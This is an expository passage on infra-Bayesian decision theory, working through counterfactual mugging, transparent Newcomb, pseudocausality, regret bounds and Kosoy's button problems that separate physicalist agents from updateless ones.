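In counterfactual mugging, the learner learns to refuse even when each of its acts is foreseen, because it compares only what each act brings after tails, as an agent that conditions in the ordinary way does. In transparent Newcomb with an error rate of 0.01, a learner that keeps separate estimates for full and empty boxes sometimes finds B full because of an error. Taking both boxes then yields 1 more, so it learns to take both and earns 2.00 per round instead of 99.01. These errors, which let an infra-Bayesian agent expose a wrong guess, lead this learner to the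 worse choice.

The choice of benchmark can introduce the same mistake. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes a common measure of regret for repeated choices against an opponent, which compares the agent's earnings with what the best fixed act would have earned against the same moves. In the closed-box game with a perfect predictor, a constant one-boxer gets 10 each round but would have got 11 by taking both boxes with the same contents, so its regret is 1 per round. A constant two-boxer gets 1 each round and has no regret. Infra-Bayesian regret avoids this mistake if the hypothesis includes Omega's response, because it compares the outcomes each policy would lead to.

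A learner could instead treat whole plans as its options, choosing one before each round and sticking to it. The mugging then has two options and transparent Newcomb has four. Against a perfect Omega, the four plans pay 100, 0, 100 and 1, and a standard bound that Kosoy quotes for slot-machine problems guarantees an average above 99.9 over a million rounds. Kosoy dismisses this approach as blind trial and error because it makes no use of regularities in the world. It also scales badly, since a round with 20 possible situations and two acts in each has more than a million plans.

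### Is a perfect predictor unfair?

Kosoy thinks Newcomb-like problems matter because they show where a standard method of choosing gives silly answers. Kosoy also thinks the methods worth testing are ones that learn. Causal and evidential decision theory both assume the agent already knows how the world works.

A learner must be willing to discard a hypothesis when it observes something the hypothesis rules out, and to act on the others. But without pseudocausality, a problem can reward the agent for what it would do in situations that have probability zero. To earn the reward, the agent must be disposed to keep following a hypothesis after seeing proof that it is false. Kosoy concludes that pseudocausality should be part of the definition of a fair problem, but calls this debatable.

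This argument applies to the mugging with a coin that always lands heads. UDT recommends being disposed to pay on tails, but an agent that saw tails would know it had been wrong about the coin, and might well also doubt its other beliefs about Omega. It would be odd to require the agent to pay 100 based on a theory that its own observation had refuted.

Every decision theory needs a standard for which problems are fair. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a problem that rewards agents for being the kind that picks the alphabetically first option, and doing badly on it doesn't show that an agent is irrational. UDT usually counts a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's policy, not on how the agent arrived at it. This standard excludes Yudkowsky's problem but little else, and both the always-heads mugging and transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor count as fair. Kosoy uses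 a narrower standard and accepts its drawback, which is that in the problems it excludes, an agent may wish beforehand that it were built to act differently.

The critic who objected to Nirvana replied that a good learner should handle such problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy answered that an impossibility theorem probably rules this out, but did not state one. A small case of such a theorem is easy to prove.

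Suppose Omega tosses its coin once, before the first day, and the result holds forever. On tails, it asks for 100 every day. On heads, it gives 10,000 on each day that the agent would have paid after tails. Treat "heads" and "tails" as separate hypotheses. If the agent's plan is to pay on a fraction f of the days after tails, its average regret is 10,000(1 − f) under "heads" and 100f under "tails". No plan can bring both to zero, so the pair is not learnable. This is because the rewards under "heads" depend on what the agent would do after tails, which that hypothesis rules out. The problem does not come from a trap, since the agent can change its behaviour on any day.

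The same coin can instead be modeled by a single hypothesis that gives each side a probability of 1/2. This hypothesis is pseudocausal, and the agent has nothing left to learn. After tails, it pays 100 every day forever, as a UDT agent would. A defender of UDT can therefore reject the standard that the separate hypotheses failed, because low regret after tails is the goal of someone who refuses to pay, and UDT isn't meant to guarantee it.

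Some people who are sympathetic to UDT worry about this too. A very broad prior will include strange worlds, such as one whose inhabitants reward the agent for refusing every counterfactual mugging elsewhere. An ordinary learner can gather evidence that it doesn't live in that world and discount it. An updateless agent keeps counting the rewards there at their original weight, so they may shape its behaviour permanently. Wei Dai replied that ordinary Bayesian agents face similar trouble from gods who reward odd behaviour after death, and that a reasonable prior would give all such stories little weight. That may be enough, but the agent then has to rely on its prior to discount worlds that an ordinary learner could discount using evidence.

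Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor is a weaker example for Kosoy than the always-heads mugging. UDT asks the agent to take only B when B is full, and the perfect-predictor hypothesis implies that an agent with that plan will find B full. Suppose the only rival hypothesis is that nobody makes predictions and B is always full. The agent can plan to take both boxes in the first round, whatever it sees. If B is full, the perfect-predictor hypothesis is false, and the agent takes both boxes from then on. If B is empty, the rival hypothesis is false, and from then on the agent takes only B whenever B is full. With this plan, the agent loses 99 once if Omega is real and nothing otherwise.

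So these two hypotheses are learnable, although one of them lacks pseudocausality. The agent drops whichever hypothesis its observations contradict, as Kosoy says a learner should. It can learn this way because its hypotheses link plans to outcomes and it knows what it planned. Acts and observations alone would not be enough, since an agent that takes both boxes when B is empty may or may not have been willing to leave box A alone if B had been full.

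Pseudocausality also draws an awkward line between fair and unfair problems, since it separates an Omega that never errs from one that almost never does. Kosoy has left open the possibility of a standard between pseudocausality and UDT's. Kosoy later acknowledged that an agent built on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a newer version of the theory, would take one box when this game is repeated.

Kosoy and Appel proved that an agent optimal for a prior learns any learnable class. Gelb proved that pseudocausality is sufficient for an agent with hard-coded guesses to approach the optimum over many rounds. The claim that learners must fail without pseudocausality is still a conjecture, and the two-hypothesis example shows that any such theorem would need further conditions.

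### What the newer regret bounds cover

A proof that a class is learnable in the limit doesn't establish how long learning takes. Kosoy's 2024 thesis gives rates for a generalised slot-machine problem. Each machine has an unknown credal set of outcome distributions, and an adversary picks from that set in every round. The agent's benchmark is the best worst-case value it could secure if it knew the sets. Kosoy's algorithm builds on a standard method that acts on the most favourable estimate consistent with the data, so the agent does well if the estimate is right and otherwise learns that it was wrong.

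Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend this to a much wider range of problems. A model M assigns each option a a credal set M(a) of distributions over what the agent will observe. Let $f^M(a)$ be the lowest expected reward that M(a) allows, and write θ ⊨ M if the actual environment θ always stays within those sets. Over T rounds, the regret of policy π is

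$$\mathrm{REG}(\pi,M,T)=\max_{\theta\,\models\,M}\Big(T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\Big).$$

They call a problem learnable if this regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1, so that the average shortfall per round approaches zero. Several models can be true at once, and an agent with low regret on all of them does about as well as the highest guarantee among the true models. An agent facing an honest Omega would therefore not be limited to the guarantee of a vaguer model that also allows for dishonesty.

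Their algorithm forecasts with a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis acts as a bettor that makes money if it is true and the market's forecasts stray outside its credal set. Total wealth is fixed, so no bettor can profit forever, and the forecasts must come to agree with every true hypothesis. Such forecasts can still be too optimistic. If the hypothesis is that a machine pays at least 0.7, and the machine actually pays 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 never conflicts with the hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits when forecasts of reward are too high. The agent then chooses so as to limit its shortfall on the hypotheses that it could not easily tell apart from its forecast.

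For problems with a finite number of visible states, this gives regret that grows roughly as the square root of T. The best previous bound grew as T to the power 2/3. Halving the average regret per round now takes about 4 times as many rounds, compared with 8 times under the old bound. But the new algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can match it.

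These results cover policy-dependent problems in principle. Appel and Kosoy allow an "option" to be a whole plan for an episode, and their definitions allow outcomes to depend on the plan itself, not just on the acts taken. A model could therefore treat each of Omega's games as one episode and assign the correct outcomes to each plan, even if the predictor is perfect. But Appel and Kosoy don't work out a Newcomb-like example.

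The regret bound for problems with visible states is of little use here. In those problems, the set of possible next outcomes depends only on the step, the current state and the agent's act. A model of the mugging in this form must therefore allow any gift from 0 to 10,000 on heads, whatever the agent would do on tails. The most the agent can guarantee itself is 0, by refusing to pay, and in transparent Newcomb it is 1. Low regret then requires earning only about 0 per round in the mugging and 1 in transparent Newcomb, while UDT's values are 4,950 and 100.

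A better model would treat Omega's guess as a hidden state, as Gelb's encoding does. Before the thesis appeared, Kosoy wrote that the mugging needs models with hidden states. Kosoy added that nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for such models, but that one very likely exists. The 2025 bound is for models with visible states, so it doesn't apply here.

### How much low regret guarantees

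David Matolcsi, a critic of infra-Bayesianism, considers the guarantees that its proponents can currently prove fairly weak, though he thinks the theory may be progress. He illustrates a gap in ordinary learning theory with an example in which act X has a loss of 0 and act Y a loss of 1, whatever the agent observes. Under all of the agent's hypotheses, its observations are independent random draws. A policy that plays Y for as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, and X ever after, has almost no regret on any of these hypotheses, because the pattern should soon break. In a world where the pattern never breaks, the agent loses 1 in every round. An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid this by including a hypothesis that allows any sequence of observations, since low regret on that hypothesis requires playing X nearly all the time.

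But a worst-case guarantee only ensures a minimum reward. Suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns it, and that leaving the stove alone guarantees at least 0.5 per round. Then the weather improves, and leaving the stove alone yields 0.8. If touching the stove lowers the reward by 0.3, the agent can touch it in every round and still have no regret, because it still gets 0.5. Matolcsi finds it strange that an unrelated improvement can remove the guarantee that an agent will avoid a known harm.

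Kosoy replied that a natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis recommended it. A rich enough set of hypotheses may always contain one, so some experimentation is probably unavoidable. But Kosoy also gave an example in which the worst-case rule permits pure waste. Observation q carries a loss of 1 and act b a loss of 0.1, while observation p and act a carry none. If the agent has no idea what determines its observations, the worst case is that it always sees q. A policy of taking b whenever it has just seen p is therefore optimal by the worst-case rule, even though each b adds a needless loss of 0.1.

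Transparent Newcomb has the same slack. With hard-coded environments and a perfect Omega, the agent's benchmark is 1 per round. It has zero regret whether it leaves box A alone in half of the rounds and earns about 50 per round on average, or never leaves it alone and earns 1.

### The 2026 implementation

The agent that Aryal and colleagues built is a first step towards testing such claims. It stores only the corners of its set of measures, since the worst case always lies at one of them. In each round, it computes the worst-case value of every policy on a finite list, follows the policy with the highest one, and updates on what it sees.

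In their Newcomb test, with prizes of 1 and 10, the list contained different probabilities p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α read the agent's policy and filled the closed box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The policy's expected reward is therefore

$$V(p) = 11 - 10\alpha + p\,(20\alpha - 11).$$

The last term changes sign at α = 0.55, so the agent switched from taking two boxes to taking one at that accuracy. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. A value-based learner in the same game would gradually shift towards taking both boxes, even at α = 1.

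Aryal and colleagues' agent knew the game in advance, so the test involved no learning. The box was closed, so the agent also had no observation to update on before choosing, and that update is the step that makes counterfactual mugging and transparent Newcomb difficult. The agent did learn in the slot-machine experiments, where it had to find out which machine paid more often. But Aryal and colleagues describe their regret bounds as linear, so the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall does not shrink as the agent plays more rounds.

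## Two button problems that separate physicalist agents from updateless ones

Infra-Bayesian physicalism treats the agent as part of the physical world. Kosoy at first thought it supported the argument that we shouldn't expect learners to succeed in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, but conceded that it doesn't after Marcus Ogren pointed this out. Kosoy then described two other problems in which a physicalist agent might still depart from UDT.

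In both problems, the agent presses a button before choosing one box or two. Kosoy stated each problem in a few sentences in a LessWrong comment, without calculations. The values below come from applying the theory's published definitions.

### How the agent finds itself in the world

Ordinary infra-Bayesian hypotheses describe what the agent will observe if it acts in a given way. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) instead uses hypotheses that describe the world from outside, with no special place for the agent. Each hypothesis covers the state of the physical world, the outputs of programs, and the connection between the two.

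That connection determines which programs the world runs. Roughly, the world runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program returned a different output. Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of 7 × 9. The world has run that computation if someone arranges 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid, because the arrangement settles the answer, but not if nothing depends on the answer.

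The agent knows its own program, which takes a history of acts and observations and returns the next act. It finds itself by looking for places where the world runs this program. Kosoy gives an example in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan. Suppose the program determines which hand the agent raises on seeing a red room. If, under a hypothesis, the world would look different depending on the choice, then the world runs the program on that input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

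A predictor can run the program too. In transparent Newcomb, the contents of box B depend on what the program returns for a full box, so the world runs it on that input even when Omega leaves B empty. The hypothesis doesn't need to fix Omega's guess in advance, because the guess and the agent's action are both outputs of the same program.

### Which acts the agent answers for

To evaluate a policy, the agent supposes that its program's outputs match the policy and takes the worst case over whatever remains uncertain. The simplest method, which UDT uses, is to suppose that the outputs match after every possible history. Kosoy and Appel reject this method because it makes the agent responsible for copies of itself that have false memories.

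Kosoy told Filan that such an agent could never learn anything with certainty. If it remembered doing an experiment, it would have to allow that someone might have just started its program with that memory already in place. It would have to consider what its next act would cause in that case too, and could not rely on the remembered result alone.

Kosoy and Appel therefore limit which outputs a policy controls. Let G be the agent's program and h a history. An assignment y lists an output for every program, and α is the set of assignments that the physical world leaves open. The agent supposes that G does what the policy prescribes after h only if, for every earlier point g in h and the act a that h records there,

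$$G_y(g) = a \quad \text{for every } y \in \alpha.$$

This means the world must have settled what the program does at each earlier step, and the program must have returned the acts recorded in h. (A further condition, on the reliability of any computer the agent uses, doesn't matter here.) If either requirement fails, the agent treats its behaviour after h as a fact outside its control.

In transparent Newcomb, the agent takes no action before it could see a full box, so what it would do on seeing one counts whether or not it ever does. In later rounds, the earlier actions are ones it really took. The hypothesis rules out an Omega that wrongly expects a one-boxer to take both boxes, so the four policies keep UDT's values of 100, 0, 100 and 1. The agent therefore takes only B when B is full.

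This result also depends on what the agent cares about. In the 2021 theory, a selfish agent judges its situation by its best-off copy. Suppose Omega predicts a two-boxer by simulating it in front of a full box and lets the simulation continue until the copy receives 101. The selfish agent would then value two/two at 101 and take both boxes. If Omega stops the simulation as soon as it has its answer, the theory assumes the worst about the rest of that copy's life, so two/two is worth only 1. Kosoy and Appel suggest stopping the simulation early as a repair. They also suggest an agent that counts only what happens to copies outside simulations, and the calculations below assume such an agent.

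### The button the agent does not press

In Kosoy's first problem, the agent presses button A or button B and then faces Newcomb's original choice. An open box holds 1, and a closed box holds 100 or nothing. Omega fills the closed box if and only if the agent would take one box after pressing A and also after pressing B. The agent is not allowed to choose at random.

Suppose it presses A. The case where it presses B is the same with the letters exchanged.

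| After A | After B | UDT's value | Physicalist worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | 100 | 0 |
| one box | two boxes | 0 | 0 |
| two boxes | one box | 1 | 1 |
| two boxes | two boxes | 1 | 1 |

A UDT agent takes one box after either button and gets 100. The physicalist agent controls what it does after A but not what it does after B, because a history in which it pressed B contains an act that its program did not return. If it has no other information about its behaviour after B, the worst case is that it would take both boxes, which leaves the closed box empty. Taking one box after A is then worth 0 and taking both is worth 1, so the agent takes both.

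Kosoy's explanation is that the agent regards whoever pressed the other button as "not really me". *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* contains a result with the same consequence. The paper's definition assigns the same value to two policies that differ only after acts they would never take. UDT values the first two policies in the table at 100 and 0, while the physicalist agent values them equally. If an agent of this kind picks the best policy and looks up its acts in that policy, it has no reason to prefer one entry over another for what follows B, so its behaviour after B is undetermined.

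Kosoy was right to write only that a physicalist agent "might" take two boxes. A hypothesis could imply that the program makes the same choice whichever button it remembers pressing, in which case taking one box after A would guarantee a full box. If the agent gives this hypothesis a weight of r, and otherwise has no information about what it would do after B, one box is worth 100r and two boxes are worth 1, so it takes one box whenever r is above 0.01. An agent that can inspect its own program might easily be that confident.

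The gap also depends on Omega's rule. If Omega filled the box for agents that would take one box after at least one of the buttons, the physicalist agent could guarantee a full box by taking one box after A, and it would get 100. A UDT agent would get 101 by pressing A and taking both boxes, while being disposed to take one box after B.

A defender of UDT can fairly object that the first problem is easy, because an agent needs only the rule "take one box whatever I pressed", and Omega is asking about its real program. The physicalist can reply that the program would have to run on a memory of something the agent never did, which would give the agent reason to distrust everything else it remembers. That reply is stronger when the memory is fabricated than when the agent's finger slipped. After a slip, the verdict can depend on how the theorist writes the history. If the history records the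 slip as the agent's own act, the agent isn't responsible for what it does next, and the theory gives it no advice. If the history records that the agent aimed for A and then saw B go down, the agent is responsible for what it does next.

### The light that is never green

In the second problem, the agent sees a red or green light, presses A or B, and then faces the same two boxes. The light is always red, but Omega fills the closed box if the agent would take one box after seeing green and pressing A, or if it would do so after seeing green and pressing B.

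The next table considers policies that treat both buttons alike.

| After green | After red | UDT's value | Physicalist worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | 100 | 0 |
| one box | two boxes | 101 | 1 |
| two boxes | one box | 0 | 0 |
| two boxes | two boxes | 1 | 1 |

The UDT agent would take one box after green, so Omega fills the closed box. The agent then sees red, takes both boxes and gets 101. The physicalist agent also takes both boxes after red but counts on only 1. Under this hypothesis, it has no reason to take one box after green.

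Whichever button the agent would press after green, taking one box after that button would satisfy Omega's rule. The difficulty is that Omega doesn't need to know which button that is. It can run the program on a memory of seeing green and pressing A, and again on a memory of seeing green and pressing B, without ever running it on the green light alone. The world then leaves open which button the program would press, so the agent isn't accountable for the program's output on either memory. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy described this kind of gap as a break in continuity. Someone runs the program on a long history, but nobody runs it on the shorter history that should have come first.

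Kosoy again explains this by appealing to learning, since an agent that remembers seeing green may decide to revise all its assumptions about the world. In the physicalist calculation, the agent's policy after green makes no difference under the always-red hypothesis, so the other hypotheses in its prior determine what it does there. The agent takes both boxes if they imply that nobody is making predictions, and one box if they imply that it faces an ordinary Newcomb predictor. If it takes one box, the real Omega fills the closed box, and the agent gets 101 after red although it had counted on 1.

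### What a predictor may fairly reward

The physicalist rule lies between UDT's standard of fairness and pseudocausality. It lets a predictor reward what the agent would do after an observation that never occurs, as in transparent Newcomb, as long as the world runs the agent's program at each earlier step and the acts the agent remembers are its own.

The physicalist rule is less closely tied to learning than Kosoy's explanation suggests. In a version of the second problem without buttons, Omega fills the closed box if the agent would take one box on seeing green, and the light is still always red. Omega now runs the program directly on the green light, and no earlier action can prevent this. Under the published definition, the agent takes into account what it would do after green and earns 101, as a UDT agent does. Yet seeing green would still refute its belief about the light. If that is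 a good reason to ignore what the agent would do after green, it applies with or without buttons.

An irrelevant change to Omega's method can also alter the agent's choice. Suppose Omega also runs the program on the green light in the original version and writes down which button the program would press, but never uses the note. Omega still fills the box for the same policies. But which button comes after green is now a fact about the world, so the agent is accountable for what it would do next. Its best policy is to take one box after green and two after red, which yields 101. A UDT agent would ignore the note. A physicalist can say that the note matters because there is now a copy of the agent whose memories of its own acts are accurate, but it is odd that an unused note should add 100.

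These results may show that the definition needs work. Kosoy and Appel called it tentative when they published it and left open how it relates to pseudocausality. Ogren's revision of the theory changes how the agent determines which programs the world runs, but does not discuss the button problems. It describes physicalist agents as using Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, which is closely related to UDT. That description is too strong if Kosoy is right about these two cases.

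Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* does not cover these two problems either. It deals with non-physicalist agents whose policies map sequences of observations to acts. A policy of pressing A therefore does not specify what the agent would do after pressing B, so Omega's rule in the first problem cannot be written in terms of such policies.

A theorem about learning could help decide whether the physicalist rule draws the line in the right place. Kosoy has sketched one for the simplest case, in which the agent can run an experiment without any loss and learn which world it is in. The theorem would say that the agent should then do as well as if it had known from the start. Kosoy and Appel had not proved this when they published the theory, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still names the lack of a learning theory as its biggest gap.
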